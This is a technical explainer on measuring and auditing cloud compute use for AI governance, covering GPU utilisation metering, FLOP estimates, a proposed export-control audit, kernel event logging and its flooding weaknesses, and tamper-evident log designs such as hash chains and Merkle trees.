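An operating system has much less information about GPU use than about CPU use. A program on the CPU sends a batch of work to the GPU's driver and may then do very little until the results come back, so it can use a few minutes of CPU time while the GPU runs all day. Control groups do not solve this, because the controllers described in the Linux kernel documentation's *cgroup v2* include one for device memory but none for GPU processing time. Operators mostly have to rely on the chip vendor's tools.

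NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, supplies a command called `nvidia-smi`. If an administrator turns on its accounting mode, the driver records each process's number, its utilisation of the GPU and GPU memory, its peak memory use, and how long it ran. The driver does not record a login ID, so to connect an entry to Kimber, the auditor has to match the process number and time with the operating system's records. The driver keeps only a limited number of entries and overwrites the oldest, so the operator must copy them out regularly.

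NVIDIA defines "GPU utilisation" as the percentage of a sampling period, lasting a second or less, during which at least one program was running on the chip. The figure does not depend on how much of the chip the program was using, so it can overstate how much compute was used. For example, the main version of the H100, a widely used AI chip, has 132 processing units. A program that keeps one of them busy and leaves the rest idle would show 100 percent utilisation while using less than 1 percent of the units. The reading can also stay near 100 percent while a program is mainly waiting for data from other chips.

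An operator can get a closer estimate of how much arithmetic was done by using NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager, which reads hardware counters. It reports the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were active. Tensor cores are circuits for multiplying matrices, and matrix multiplication is most of the arithmetic in AI training.

Sharing a GPU makes usage figures harder to interpret. Under time-slicing, the chip alternates between users, so each user gets a share of the time. NVIDIA also has a mode that runs programs from several processes on the chip at once. If two customers each had a program running for the same hour, adding up their busy time would give two GPU-hours for a single GPU. An H100 can also be divided into up to seven parts, each with its own processing units and memory. This is easier to meter because a provider can charge for each part separately, but an hour on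 one part provides less compute than an hour on the whole chip.

All these readings can be checked against electricity use. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes power use as difficult to falsify without physical modifications. A provider could not easily claim that a thousand chips were idle if they had been drawing nearly full power all month. Power use is less useful for calculating exactly how much arithmetic the chips did. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a report on how computing providers could help regulate AI, Heim, Fist and colleagues note that power does not rise in proportion to performance, and that moving data also uses energy. They suggest calibrating the estimate for each type of device.

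### Converting chip time into operations

Rules about AI training often set thresholds in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. A provider that can't count the operations directly can estimate them:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Here utilisation means the share of the chip's peak arithmetic speed that the workload achieved, which is a different quantity from the `nvidia-smi` percentage. Suppose a customer trains a model on 1,000 H100s for 30 days. The main version of the H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. If the customer achieves 40 percent of that, the calculation is:

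(989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose the provider sees in `nvidia-smi` that the chips were 100 percent busy and puts 1.00 into the formula instead of 0.40. The result is about 2.6 × 10²⁴, which is 2.5 times too high. If the legal threshold were 2 × 10²⁴, the provider would report a customer who had used only half that amount.

Using the wrong peak speed can cause an error of similar size. An H100's peak roughly doubles in 8-bit arithmetic. Its stated peak doubles again if the chip can skip certain zeros in the data, and vendors often advertise this higher figure. The estimate should use the peak for the kind of arithmetic the workload actually did, and its assumptions should be written down. For example, Heim and colleagues state that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34 percent utilisation, to reach 10²⁶ operations. With a peak of 989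 trillion operations per second per chip, about 38,000 would be enough for the same period and utilisation.

Another easy mistake is to count idle time twice. If the chips in the example had been idle for 6 of the 30 days and had run at 50 percent of peak on the other 24, their average over the month would still be 40 percent. The provider can multiply 50 percent by 24 days or 40 percent by 30 days. Multiplying 40 percent by 24 days would count the idle days twice and give a total one-fifth too low.

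### Capacity, chip-hours and operations

The same rental can therefore appear in a record as three different quantities, and a rule has to specify which one it means.

| Quantity | The example above | Rule that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity rented | 1,000 H100s, with a combined peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | A limit on how much computing power a customer may have at one time |
| Chip-hours | 720,000 H100-hours | A usage quota, or a trigger for closer checks on a customer |
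| Operations performed | About 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | A threshold for a single training run |

Capacity is the easiest to establish because the provider knows which machines it assigned to each customer. Heim and colleagues use the term "theoretical compute budget" for the most computation a customer could have done with that capacity, and treat it as an upper limit. If a customer could not have crossed a threshold even by running every chip at its peak, there is no need to estimate utilisation. For the customer with 1,000 H100s, this limit is 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic.

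A machine's nominal capacity does not show how much compute it delivered. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a preprint about a metering system for AI hardware spread over many sites, argues that nobody can calculate the shortfall from the machine's fixed specifications, so the meter has to run while the machine is working.

Most customers pay by the chip-hour, so their bills already record chip-hours. But chip-hours don't show how quickly a project used its compute. A customer could use 720,000 chip-hours by renting 1,000 chips for 30 days or 24,000 chips for 30 hours. At equal utilisation, both rentals perform the same number of FLOP, but the second customer briefly controls a much more powerful machine. An H100 can also do far more computation in an hour than an older chip, so a quota in chip-hours has to name the chip or convert between chips.

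The number of operations performed is the measure closest to the quantity a training threshold refers to. But even a perfect count gives only the customer's total, which may include other workloads. Heim and colleagues therefore treat this count, too, as an upper limit for any one workload.

FLOP would be the wrong unit for measuring some kinds of misuse. Bitcoin mining uses integer and logical operations, so a counter of floating-point operations could have read close to zero while the researcher in the 2014 case used $150,000 of computer time for mining. Processor-hours would have been more useful to a university trying to stop him.

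### A proposed audit of cloud providers

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) proposed turning these measurements into regular reports to the US government in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, first published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in August 2026. The paper is about enforcing US controls on AI chip exports, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. In a hypothetical case they described, BIS would let a foreign cloud company buy US chips only if it agreed to limit the compute it supplied to non-US customers. BIS would then need to know how much compute each customer had received. No such limit applied when they wrote, and they reported that US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026.

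In the proposed compute provisioning audit, the provider would first collect its records of which machines it allocated to which customer, along with bills, usage records and any readings of utilisation or power. It would then apply the FLOP formula to each customer. If it could not measure utilisation, it could multiply the billed chip-hours by the chip's peak speed and a standard utilisation figure, or estimate from power use. Next it would add up each customer's jobs and compare the result with the total chip-hours on the bills. Twice a year it would send the totals and supporting records to BIS or an accredited auditor.

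Much of this measurement seems feasible. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and learned that providers often already collect detailed technical data about how customers use their clusters. Avellar and Grunewald chose methods that they thought could start within about a year. To limit intrusion, they suggested auditing only customers who are in countries where forbidden uses are more likely and who exceed some number of GPU-hours in a quarter.

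The standard utilisation figure can misstate how much computing a customer did. Suppose BIS set it at 40 percent, and a skilled customer achieved 55 percent on the 1,000 H100s. The provider would report 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the customer had performed 1.4 × 10²⁴. A rule that capped chip-hours or capacity would avoid this error, though customers who used their chips more efficiently would get more computing under the same cap.

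A more serious problem is that the provider would carry out every step up to and including the report. Comparing jobs with bills would catch a job that somebody forgot to count, but not one that the provider left out of both. A provider with a good customer near the limit would have a reason to leave one out. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods depend to some degree on trusting the company under inspection, and they rate this audit's effectiveness as medium. BIS also has no system yet for accrediting auditors.

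With reports due twice a year, the audit would detect violations after the fact. If the customer in the example started training on 1 January, the run would be over by the end of the month, and BIS might not see the figure until July. To catch customers who split their work, Avellar and Grunewald want providers to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. They also warn that some of the most worrying uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not need an exceptional amount of compute, so the customer might never use enough GPU-hours to trigger an audit.

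## Recording what ran

A total of 720,000 chip-hours does not show which programs used them. To connect a measurement to a workload, an auditor needs a record of each program's start, including the file it came from and the account that started it. The kernel is a good place to make this record because every program start goes through it. Linux has had a subsystem for this since 2004, and many operators use it daily. It records a single program start reliably, but it can lose records on a busy machine, and a dishonest user can make the machine busy on purpose.

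### From a system call to the disk

Ruth Kimber's container starts Fenwick's weather simulation at 09:05. A program asks the kernel to do something by making a system call, and the call for running a new program is `execve`. Fenwick's administrator has set a rule to record every `execve` call, which leads to the following steps:

1. The process calls `execve` with the program's file name and arguments, and the processor switches to the kernel's code.
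2. The audit subsystem notes which call it is. Its hooks, which are points in the kernel's code where it can observe an operation, collect more facts as the kernel finds and loads the file.
3. When the call ends, the kernel compares it with the administrator's rules. If one matches, the kernel writes a group of text records that share a time and a serial number.
4. The records join a queue in the kernel's memory.
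5. A kernel thread sends them to a daemon called `auditd` through Netlink, a channel between the kernel and ordinary programs.
6. `auditd` writes them to a log file, and the kernel later copies the new part of the file from memory to the disk.

The main record, shortened, looks like this:

`type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1780304700.412:4501): syscall=59 success=yes pid=24914 auid=1004 uid=0 ses=57 exe="/opt/fenwick/simulate"`

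The long number is the time in seconds since the start of 1970, and 4501 is the serial number. `execve` is call 59 on 64-bit Intel and AMD machines. The login ID, 1004, is Kimber's. Another record in the group lists the program's arguments.

The record does not contain the processor time because the program has only just started, so the auditor has to get that from process accounting or the control group's counter. A second rule could record a process's exit call, but a killed process never makes that call. Renaming a mining program would still disguise it, as it would in the old Unix accounting file.

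### Audit rules, probes and provenance graphs

Recording only program starts adds little overhead. Investigators of break-ins usually want much more, including every file a program opened and every connection it made, and the Linux audit subsystem becomes slow when it records all this. Sekar, Kimm and Aich (2024), in *eAudit*, configured the subsystem to log 80 types of system call on a machine with a two-core processor. A test that repeatedly started a small program ran about 5 times slower, and one that imitated a mail server ran about 8 times slower.

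A newer method uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small programs, called probes, into a running kernel. Before loading a probe, the kernel checks that it will finish and access memory safely. The probe then runs whenever the kernel reaches the hook the administrator chose. Several widely used monitoring tools, such as Sysdig and Tetragon, work this way. Sekar and colleagues built their own, eAudit, which logs the same 80 types of call. Its average record takes 17 bytes, compared with 850 for `auditd`, partly because it stores the event type in one byte and only the last three bytes of most timestamps.

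Batching saves even more time. On a 12-core machine, Sekar and colleagues found that adding a message to the shared queue took about 0.8 microseconds and waking the program that writes the log took about 2.9. Doing both for every call would cost 3.7 microseconds per call, which is too slow for a machine that makes millions of calls a second. eAudit instead collects 100 records into a message and wakes the writer once every 8 messages:

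0.8 ÷ 100 + 2.9 ÷ 800 ≈ 0.01 microseconds per call

In exchange, up to 2,000 records can be waiting in memory on that machine, and a crash would destroy them. eAudit therefore sends the most important events, including program starts, to the writer immediately.

A probe can record the wrong file name if it reads the name too early. When a program makes a system call, it often passes the address of the name in its own memory. Another thread of the program can change the name after the probe reads it but before the kernel does, so the log shows a harmless file while the kernel opens a different one. In *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) found that 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 take at least one such address. They recommend attaching probes to the hooks for Linux Security Modules (LSMs), which the kernel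 uses for access checks. By the time the kernel reaches these hooks, it has copied the name into its own memory. In their test, an LSM probe that recorded each new process added about 1 percent to processor time. Their probes recorded the ordinary user number but not the login ID, which an operator tracing people would have to add.

Provenance systems go further by linking events into a graph of what caused what. CamFlow, a research system, uses LSM hooks to record how information moves between processes, files and network connections from the time the machine starts. Arrows in the graph can only point backward in time. If a process reads a file and then writes to it, the process and the file would each seem to depend on the other. CamFlow avoids this loop by creating new versions of both as information passes between them, as Pasquier, Han and colleagues (2018) explain in *Runtime Analysis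 of Whole-System Provenance*.

The kernel recorded only root's login ID for the mining job that Kimber hid in root's schedule, but a graph like this could trace the job to her. It would link her text editor to the schedule file, the file to cron, and cron to the mining program. But because cron reads the whole file, the graph would also link her edit to every legitimate job that cron started from it afterwards.

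| Design | What it records | What it misses | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux audit subsystem | System calls that the administrator selects, with login ID and session | Which container a process belongs to | Programs 5 to 8 times slower with 80 types of call (Sekar and colleagues) |
| eBPF probes on system calls (eAudit) | The same calls, in compact form | File names changed after the probe reads them | 4 to 5 percent more processor time (Sekar and colleagues); 6 percent in a network test and 12 percent in a file test (Houssel and colleagues) |
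| Whole-system provenance (CamFlow) | Flows of information between processes, files and connections | Some flows, unless the operator installs a modified kernel | 45 percent more processor time in a file test and 55 percent in a network test (Houssel and colleagues) |

CamFlow's graphs can be incomplete, which makes its overhead harder to justify. In two of the three tests by Houssel and colleagues, it lost about 95 percent of events, though it lost none in the third, which only started programs. eAudit lost no events in any of the tests, but it does not build a graph while it records. For tracing compute, a compact list of events that an investigator can turn into a graph later seems the better choice.

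### When events arrive too fast

A queue in memory can absorb a short burst of events. If the queue holds *B* events, and events arrive at a rate of *a* per second while the daemon writes them at a lower rate, *w*, the queue fills in *B* ÷ (*a* − *w*) seconds. In *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023) enlarged Linux's audit queue to 77,000 messages; larger queues crashed the system. They generated up to 1.6 million events a second on each processor core. At that rate, a single core could fill the queue in about a twentieth of a second, and the audit subsystem lost about 99 percent of the events.

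When the queue is full, the kernel can drop the new record, make the program wait until there is room, or halt. These are the only choices because, without room for another record, the kernel must either lose the record or prevent the event. Writing records faster or lengthening the queue only raises the load at which the queue fills. According to Pasquier and colleagues, some earlier provenance systems used a milder form of halting. If they could not create a record of an access, for example because memory had run out, they refused that access but let the machine keep running.

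When records arrive faster than the Linux audit subsystem can handle them, it normally makes the process wait for a limited time, then drops the record and adds one to a count of lost records. An administrator can reduce the wait to zero or have the whole machine halt at the first loss. Published measurements of these losses vary widely. Sekar and colleagues saw programs slow down but no records lost, whereas Jiang and colleagues saw nearly all records lost. Houssel and colleagues found that SPADE, a provenance system that gets its events from `auditd`, lost between 91 and 99 percent of them. The tests used different versions of Linux and different loads, so an auditor should ask for the count of lost records on the actual machine. The count doesn't identify which records are missing.

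### Flooding the log on purpose

Jiang and colleagues studied what happens when someone deliberately overloads the recorder. They used the term "super producer" for a process that generates more events than the recorder can handle. Such a process does not need root privilege, and an attacker may not need to run anything on the machine, because a flood of requests can turn an ordinary web application into a super producer.

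In their main experiment, the researchers ran two web applications on one 16-core server. They sent one of them heavy traffic from 20 simulated visitors, waited three to five minutes, and then broke into the other through a known flaw. They counted an attack as successful if the log contained nothing about the attacker's connection. They made 120 attempts against each recorder, then repeated the experiment with the two applications in separate control groups.

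| Recorder | Attacks hidden, normal settings | Attacks hidden, separate control groups |
|---|---|---|
| Linux audit subsystem | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Sysdig | 120 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| LTTng (a tracing tool) | 107 of 120 | 107 of 120 |
| NODROP | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

Control groups hardly helped, because the busy application stayed within its processor limit while both applications sent events to the same recorder. When the researchers changed Sysdig to pause programs instead of dropping events, the application without heavy traffic lost up to 84 percent of its performance. An attacker could use such a recorder to severely slow another service on the same machine.

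NODROP, the researchers' own design, gives each thread a separate buffer for recorded events. A thread is a sequence of instructions running within a process. When the buffer is full or the thread ends, the kernel pauses the thread and runs the recording code inside that thread's process, using the thread's own share of processor time. The thread continues once the code has emptied the buffer. A super producer therefore mainly slows itself down. In one test with a super producer running, NODROP slowed the web server Nginx by at most 5.1 percent on a single-core virtual machine and 0.5 percent on one with 32 cores, compared with using no recorder.

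This puts the recorder inside a process that may belong to the suspect. To protect the recorder, NODROP loads its code at a random address, gives it separate memory, and uses a feature of Intel processors to block the rest of the process from that memory. On average, applications ran 6.58 percent slower than on Linux without a recorder. Programs that constantly use files slowed down much more. For example, the mail-server test took 19 to 34 percent longer per transaction on 32-core machines.

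NODROP would also affect metering, because the time it spends recording counts towards the customer's processor time. A customer who pays by the second would therefore pay for the audit. By Liu and Ding's standard, the meter would read a few percent too high. A provider could correct for this by timing the recording code separately.

A customer could try to hide a mining program on a shared machine by flooding the log for a few seconds while the program starts. The start might then be missing from the log, but the control group's processor-time counter would still rise, because the kernel updates it directly instead of sending an event through the queue. An auditor who compares the two would find hours of processor time that no logged program explains. This is a good reason to keep the totals separate from the event log.

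### Giving the recorder enough processor time

NODROP supports only old versions of Linux, such as 4.15. In *No Provenance Left Behind*, a paper for a conference next April, Mao, Ujcich and Ma (2027) report that it can cause a deadlock or a crash on newer kernels because it makes the kernel wait at points where waiting is unsafe. Their alternative, Venus, leaves the recorder as it is and changes the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which task runs next.

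Venus places most tasks in a main queue and those likely to overload the recorder in other queues, each with a minimum waiting time. To choose the next task, it divides the time since each of the other queues last ran by that queue's waiting time. It runs the queue with the highest result, or the main queue if no result reaches 1. For example, if three queues have waiting times of 2, 4 and 8 units and all last ran 8 units ago, the results are 4, 2 and 1, so the first queue runs. A small neural network assigns tasks to queues, using features such as how many events a task has generated and how much buffer space is left. During training, the network is penalized for dropped events and rewarded for keeping the processor busy.

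In a test that scanned a large directory with many processes at once, Sysdig lost 39 percent of events under Linux's default scheduler and over 98 percent under two others. It lost none under Venus. eAudit lost none under the default scheduler but 15 percent under one of the alternatives, so a recorder that works in one configuration may fail in another.

Mao and colleagues report that programs ran 3.4 percent faster on average under Venus than under the default scheduler. But in the two tests with the most events, programs monitored by Sysdig took about 49 percent longer on average, because Venus held them back until the recorder caught up. Short messages between processes took about 20 times as long with eAudit, though still under 0.3 milliseconds. Mao and colleagues state that Venus does not formally guarantee a complete record. A version with simple rules in place of the neural network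 lost no events either, so the network's main benefit was speed.

### A year of records

A complete log also has to fit on the disks. Sekar and colleagues ran the mail-server test for three minutes and collected 9 GB from Sysdig, 26 GB from `auditd` and 41 GB from CamFlow. They calculated that at a tenth of that activity, even Sysdig would produce over 400 GB per machine per day, which is about 158 TB a year.

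Most machines are less busy than this. Mao and colleagues measured system calls per second for several programs. Multiplying each rate by the average record size and the number of seconds in a year gives an estimate of the size of a year's log. These estimates are rough because the record sizes come from the mail-server test.

| Continuous activity | Calls per second | eAudit (17 bytes) | Sysdig (175 bytes) | `auditd` (850 bytes) |
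|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web application (Django) | 4,328 | 2.3 TB | 24 TB | 116 TB |
| Compiling a large program (LLVM) | 14,892 | 8 TB | 82 TB | 399 TB |
| Mail-server test at a tenth of its speed | 31,666 | 17 TB | 175 TB | 849 TB |

The customer in the earlier example who rented 1,000 GPUs would use 125 machines if each held eight. At the web application's rate, a year of logs from those machines would take up about 290 TB with eAudit and 14,500 TB with `auditd`. A log of program starts alone would be far smaller. If a machine started 100,000 programs a day and each start took 2,000 bytes, that machine's log would take up 73 GB a year.

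An operator can reduce the log by filtering, for example by recording only one customer's container. Houssel and colleagues found that the overhead depends on when the filtering happens. In a test that started many programs, a probe attached directly to the container's control group added 0.45 percent to processor time, while recording everything and filtering it afterwards added 1.66 percent. But filtering by container would miss work that the container asked a daemon outside it to do.

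Other methods merge or delete records after capture. CPR merges repeated events when doing so does not change which events could have caused others. If a program reads the same file 1,000 times in a row, the log can keep one entry with the first and last times. An investigator can still tell that the program read the file, but not how often or at what intervals, which might have helped to distinguish a simulation from a training run. LogGC deletes the history of temporary files that no longer exist and affected nothing else. It could remove a mining program's settings file from the log if the program read the file once and then deleted it.

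Reducing the log also takes processor time, so it does not solve the flooding problem. Jiang and colleagues built the reduction method CPR into Sysdig's kernel component, where it removed more than 70 percent of events but could handle only about 2,000 a second on each core. A super producer, a process that floods the log with events, could easily generate 100,000 a second. It makes more sense to reduce the log later on another machine, and to keep program starts, logins and usage totals in full.

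### What the kernel cannot see

Even a complete kernel log leaves out most of what a program computes. Arithmetic does not require a system call, so a program can load its data and work for hours without adding a line to the log. Programs that run scripts are a common example. If Kimber starts `python train.py`, the kernel records that Python started with that argument, and it can record which files Python opened, but it does not interpret the instructions in the script.

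When a program uses a GPU, the kernel can record that a process opened the GPU's device file and asked the driver for memory. On current NVIDIA systems, the program then normally sends work to the chip by writing to memory that the driver has already shared with it, without a system call each time. The audit log may therefore contain no more entries for a million matrix multiplications than for ten. Identifying the type of workload takes other evidence, such as power use and network traffic.

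A probe can come closer by attaching to a function in a program or library, such as the one that sends work to the GPU. The operator would then have a count of requests to the GPU and perhaps their sizes. But a customer could avoid the probe by using a modified copy of the library, so the count is better suited to finding performance problems than to detecting cheating.

### Recording from outside a rented machine

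All these methods assume that whoever wants the record controls the kernel. A customer who rents a whole physical machine, known as bare metal, usually installs the operating system, so the customer can turn off the recorder or install a kernel that omits certain programs from the log. If the provider wants recording that the customer can't switch off, it has to record from outside that operating system.

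A provider can use the hypervisor to read the memory of a customer's virtual machine and work out which processes are running. *BlueGuard*, by Orenbach, Ailabouni and colleagues, reports that large cloud companies widely use this technique, called virtual machine introspection. However, existing introspection systems can't inspect bare-metal machines, and some take processor time from the customers they monitor.

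The alternative is a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system. The provider can control the card while the customer controls the rest of the machine. *BlueGuard* (2025) describes a system that uses a DPU to read the machine's memory directly. It reports that, in tests, the system detected changes 4.3 times faster than earlier work and monitored tens of virtual machines at once.

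NVIDIA already sells a service called Argus that reads the host's memory from a DPU and reports new processes with their numbers and names, according to *DOCA Documentation v3.0.0*. It also reports SHA-256 hashes of running programs, which would expose a known mining program that someone had renamed `simulate`. But a miner who recompiled the program with a small change would get a new hash. In that version, Argus supported only Linux on x86 processors.

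*DPUaudit* (2025) describes a research design that applies the same idea to event logs. Ordinarily, a program on the monitored machine sends the log elsewhere, which uses processor time, and the program itself needs protection. In DPUaudit, the DPU pulls the events from the machine instead. Peking University's PKU OS Lab, which lists both DPUaudit and NODROP among its work, describes the overhead as near zero.

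Pulling events makes it harder to interfere with their delivery, but the events still originate on the customer's machine, so a customer with a modified kernel could keep a program's start out of them. Reading memory directly is harder to fool, since a running program has to be in memory somewhere, but the DPU has to interpret the kernel's lists to find it. A modified kernel can remove a process from those lists or arrange them unexpectedly. It may also be able to restrict which parts of memory the DPU can read.

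A provider could respond by allowing only approved kernels on machines subject to audit, but this would remove much of the reason for renting bare metal. Customers who encrypt their memory to keep the provider out would also defeat the DPU, which would read only encrypted data. The provider would then have only its rental records and outside measurements such as electricity use.

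## Making the record tamper-evident

Even if the kernel has recorded Fenwick's program starts and processor time correctly, somebody may later want to change the log. An intruder might gain root privilege on a machine whose operator is honest, then delete the evidence of the break-in. The provider is harder to guard against, because it controls the machine from the first day and can plan the false record before the job starts. A tamper-evident record lets an auditor detect later changes but does not necessarily prevent them.

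Intruders often tamper with logs. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020) cites reports that 72 percent of incident response specialists have found tampered logs during an investigation. It adds that some widely available break-in tools can gain root and wipe the logs with a single command. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) gives 72 percent as the share of investigations in which analysts found tampering, which would be a much stronger claim. Neither figure covers providers that falsify their own usage records.

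### Chaining the records

The simplest defence is a hash chain, in which each hash covers both the new record and the previous hash:

Y_j = H(Y_{j−1} ‖ X_j)

Here X_j is record number j, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Suppose four jobs used 5, 8, 3 and 7 hours. A toy hash function multiplies the previous value by 10, adds the new record, and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. Starting from 0, the chain is 5, 58, 1, 17. If someone changes the 8 to a 4, the chain becomes 5, 54, 58, 5.

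An auditor who wrote down the 17 can recalculate the chain from the altered records, get 5, and know that something has changed. The auditor needs only that one number, however long the log is, because the number depends on every earlier record. A real log would use SHA-256, because with this toy function it is easy to find other records that also produce 17.

As with a single hash, the auditor's copy of the latest value has to be kept where root cannot access it. Records added since the auditor last received a value are unprotected.

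### Destroying old keys

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, written by Schneier and Kelsey in the late 1990s, describes a log for machines that can't contact an auditor often, such as an electronic wallet that only occasionally connects to a bank. The method uses a message authentication code (MAC), a short value calculated from some data and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can calculate the right value for altered data.

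1. The machine and the auditor's computer agree on a secret starting key, A_0.
2. For each record, the machine extends the hash chain to Y_j, calculates Z_j = MAC(A_j, Y_j), and stores both with the record.
3. The machine calculates the next key, A_{j+1} = H(A_j), and overwrites the old one.

Suppose an intruder gains root just after the machine has written record 500, when the only key in memory is A_501. To alter record 200 without detection, the intruder would need A_200, but it is not feasible to run the hash function backwards to get it. The auditor, who has A_0, can apply the function 200 times to get A_200 and check record 200's MAC. This property, called forward security, protects records made before the break-in from undetected changes even if the intruder has the current key.

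The intruder can still delete records. Schneier and Kelsey admit that no cryptographic method can prevent this, and that it takes hardware such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. To help the auditor notice when the end of a log is missing, the machine finishes each log with a closing record and then destroys the last key. An intruder who removes the last 20 of 500 records can't write a valid closing record after number 480, because the key for that position is gone.

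Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each record with a separate key, which depends on the record's type. Since the hash chain covers the encrypted version, an inspector can check that the whole log is intact but read only the types of record that the auditor's computer has released. A provider could therefore let a foreign inspector check the log without revealing every customer's trade secrets.

If the log has to serve as evidence in court, a judge could not tell whether the auditor or the machine made a given MAC, because they share A_0 and either could have made it. In a mailing-list post quoted by Travis H. (2006) in *Interesting bit of a quote*, Kelsey credited Jason Holt with extending the method to digital signatures, which an auditor can check but not forge. Kelsey thought this made the method far more practical.

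Forward security does little against a dishonest provider. If the provider learns A_0 when it sets up the machine, it can calculate every later key and rewrite the entire log. If the log is inside a virtual machine, the provider can also use the hypervisor to copy a key from memory before the kernel destroys it. So the auditor needs a method that doesn't depend on the provider keeping or destroying a secret.

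### A tree with short proofs

Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* assumes that the party keeping the log is never trustworthy and requires it to keep proving that it has not changed anything. The records are stored in a Merkle tree, which hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. (This root is unrelated to the administrator's account.) The provider signs the root hash and gives it to the auditor as a commitment to everything in the log.

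Suppose a tree contains four usage records, and the provider changes record 3 from 3,000 chip-hours to 300 after signing the root hash.

| Hash | What it is calculated from | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| h1, h2 | Record 1, record 2 | The same |
| h3 | Record 3 | Different |
| h4 | Record 4 | The same |
| h12 | h1 and h2 | The same |
| h34 | h3 and h4 | Different |
| Root hash | h12 and h34 | Different |

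To check whether record 3 belongs to the signed log, the auditor asks for an inclusion proof, which consists of h4 and h12. The auditor hashes record 3, combines the result with h4 to get h34, and combines that with h12 to get the root hash. If record 3 was altered, this root hash does not match the signed one. The provider can't hide the change by sending a different h4 or h12, because it would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

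Records 1, 2 and 4 would still pass, because the provider can keep the old h3 and h34 and use them in proofs for those records. An auditor who checks only record 1 will not notice the change. Crosby and Wallach therefore insist that a log is not tamper-evident if nobody examines it, however sound its mathematics is.

Each additional level doubles the number of records but adds only one hash to the proof. A full tree of 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) records has 30 levels below the root, so proving that it contains a particular record takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. In Crosby and Wallach's design, a proof can need up to twice as many hashes when the tree is not full. Their prototype's complete proof for a record among 80 million took about 3,100 bytes. With a hash chain, the provider would have to send an average of 40 million hashes, or 800 MB.

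The auditor must also check that the log has only grown. Suppose the auditor received a root hash when the log had three records and another when it had four. If □ represents an empty place, the two root hashes are:

R_3 = H(h12 ‖ H(h3 ‖ □))

R_4 = H(h12 ‖ H(h3 ‖ h4))

The provider sends h12, h3 and h4 as a consistency proof, and the auditor uses them to calculate both root hashes. If these match the signed root hashes, the first three records are the same in both versions. If the provider had changed record 3 between the two versions, R_3 would require the old h3 and R_4 the new one, so no single set of hashes would produce both root hashes.

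A tree can also help an auditor find relevant records. Crosby and Wallach attach to each hash a summary of the records below it, such as their largest value, and include the summaries in the hashing. If an auditor asks for every job above 10,000 chip-hours, the provider can leave out any branch whose maximum is 10,000 or less, and the auditor can verify that no job above that threshold in the log is missing. The same method lets a provider delete old records under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else.

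The prototype processed 1,750 records a second on one processor core, spending most of its time on signatures. That is about 150 million records a day, which should be enough for a provider that writes one record per job but is far too slow for logging every system call on a busy machine. Working software already implements Merkle trees, including Trillian, a log server described in transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*.

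### Missing endings and conflicting copies

If a provider deletes the last five records of a signed log and presents an older signed root hash, the remaining records will still pass the checks. Sequence numbers and regular commitments make this harder. For example, a rule could require the provider to commit to its log every hour, even if no job ran, by sending the auditor a signed root hash with the next sequence number and the total number of records. An auditor who has commitment 4,000, covering 1.2 million records, will reject any later log with fewer records, and will know within the hour if commitment 4,001 does not arrive. The provider can still remove records written since the last commitment, so the time between commitments limits how much it can hide.

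A crash can look like tampering, because the checks can fail if a machine loses power before it saves its latest records and their proofs. Ahmad and colleagues argue that such false alarms are a serious weakness of tamper-evident logs, because crashes are common and administrators already receive too many alerts. An auditor who gets used to ignoring false alarms will also ignore the alarm raised when a provider switches a machine off on purpose.

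A provider can also keep two logs. In the example above, it could show a customer a log in which record 3 is 3,000 chip-hours, so that the customer pays the full bill, and show a regulator a log in which it is 300. Each log has a correctly signed root hash and its own valid proofs, so neither the customer nor the regulator can detect the problem alone.

Customers can detect a provider that keeps two logs by comparing root hashes. Crosby and Wallach suggest that customers immediately pass each commitment they receive to several auditors, who exchange them and demand consistency proofs. Alternatively, the provider could publish its commitments somewhere everyone will see the same ones, such as a newspaper. If the provider has signed two different root hashes with the same sequence number, the signatures prove that it kept two logs, and anyone can check them.

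A party that collects commitments in this way is called a witness. A witness needs only the root hashes and the consistency proofs, so a provider can use one without revealing its customers' records. But the witness has to be independent. If every witness works for the provider, or if the customer and the regulator's only witness both want to conceal the job, nobody will compare the root hashes. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one incorruptible auditor.

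Schneier and Kelsey suggested a related method in which machines record one another's latest chain values in their own logs. An intruder who rewrites one log must then also rewrite the others. This helps if the machines belong to different organisations, but a provider that owns all the machines can rewrite every log.

Crosby and Wallach also suggest that auditors could save effort by checking a random sample of commitments. If they check 5 percent, a provider that falsifies 60 commitments has about a 4.6 percent chance of escaping detection (0.95⁶⁰), but a provider that falsifies one has a 95 percent chance. Since the most important violation could be a single large training run, it would be better for at least one witness to check every commitment.

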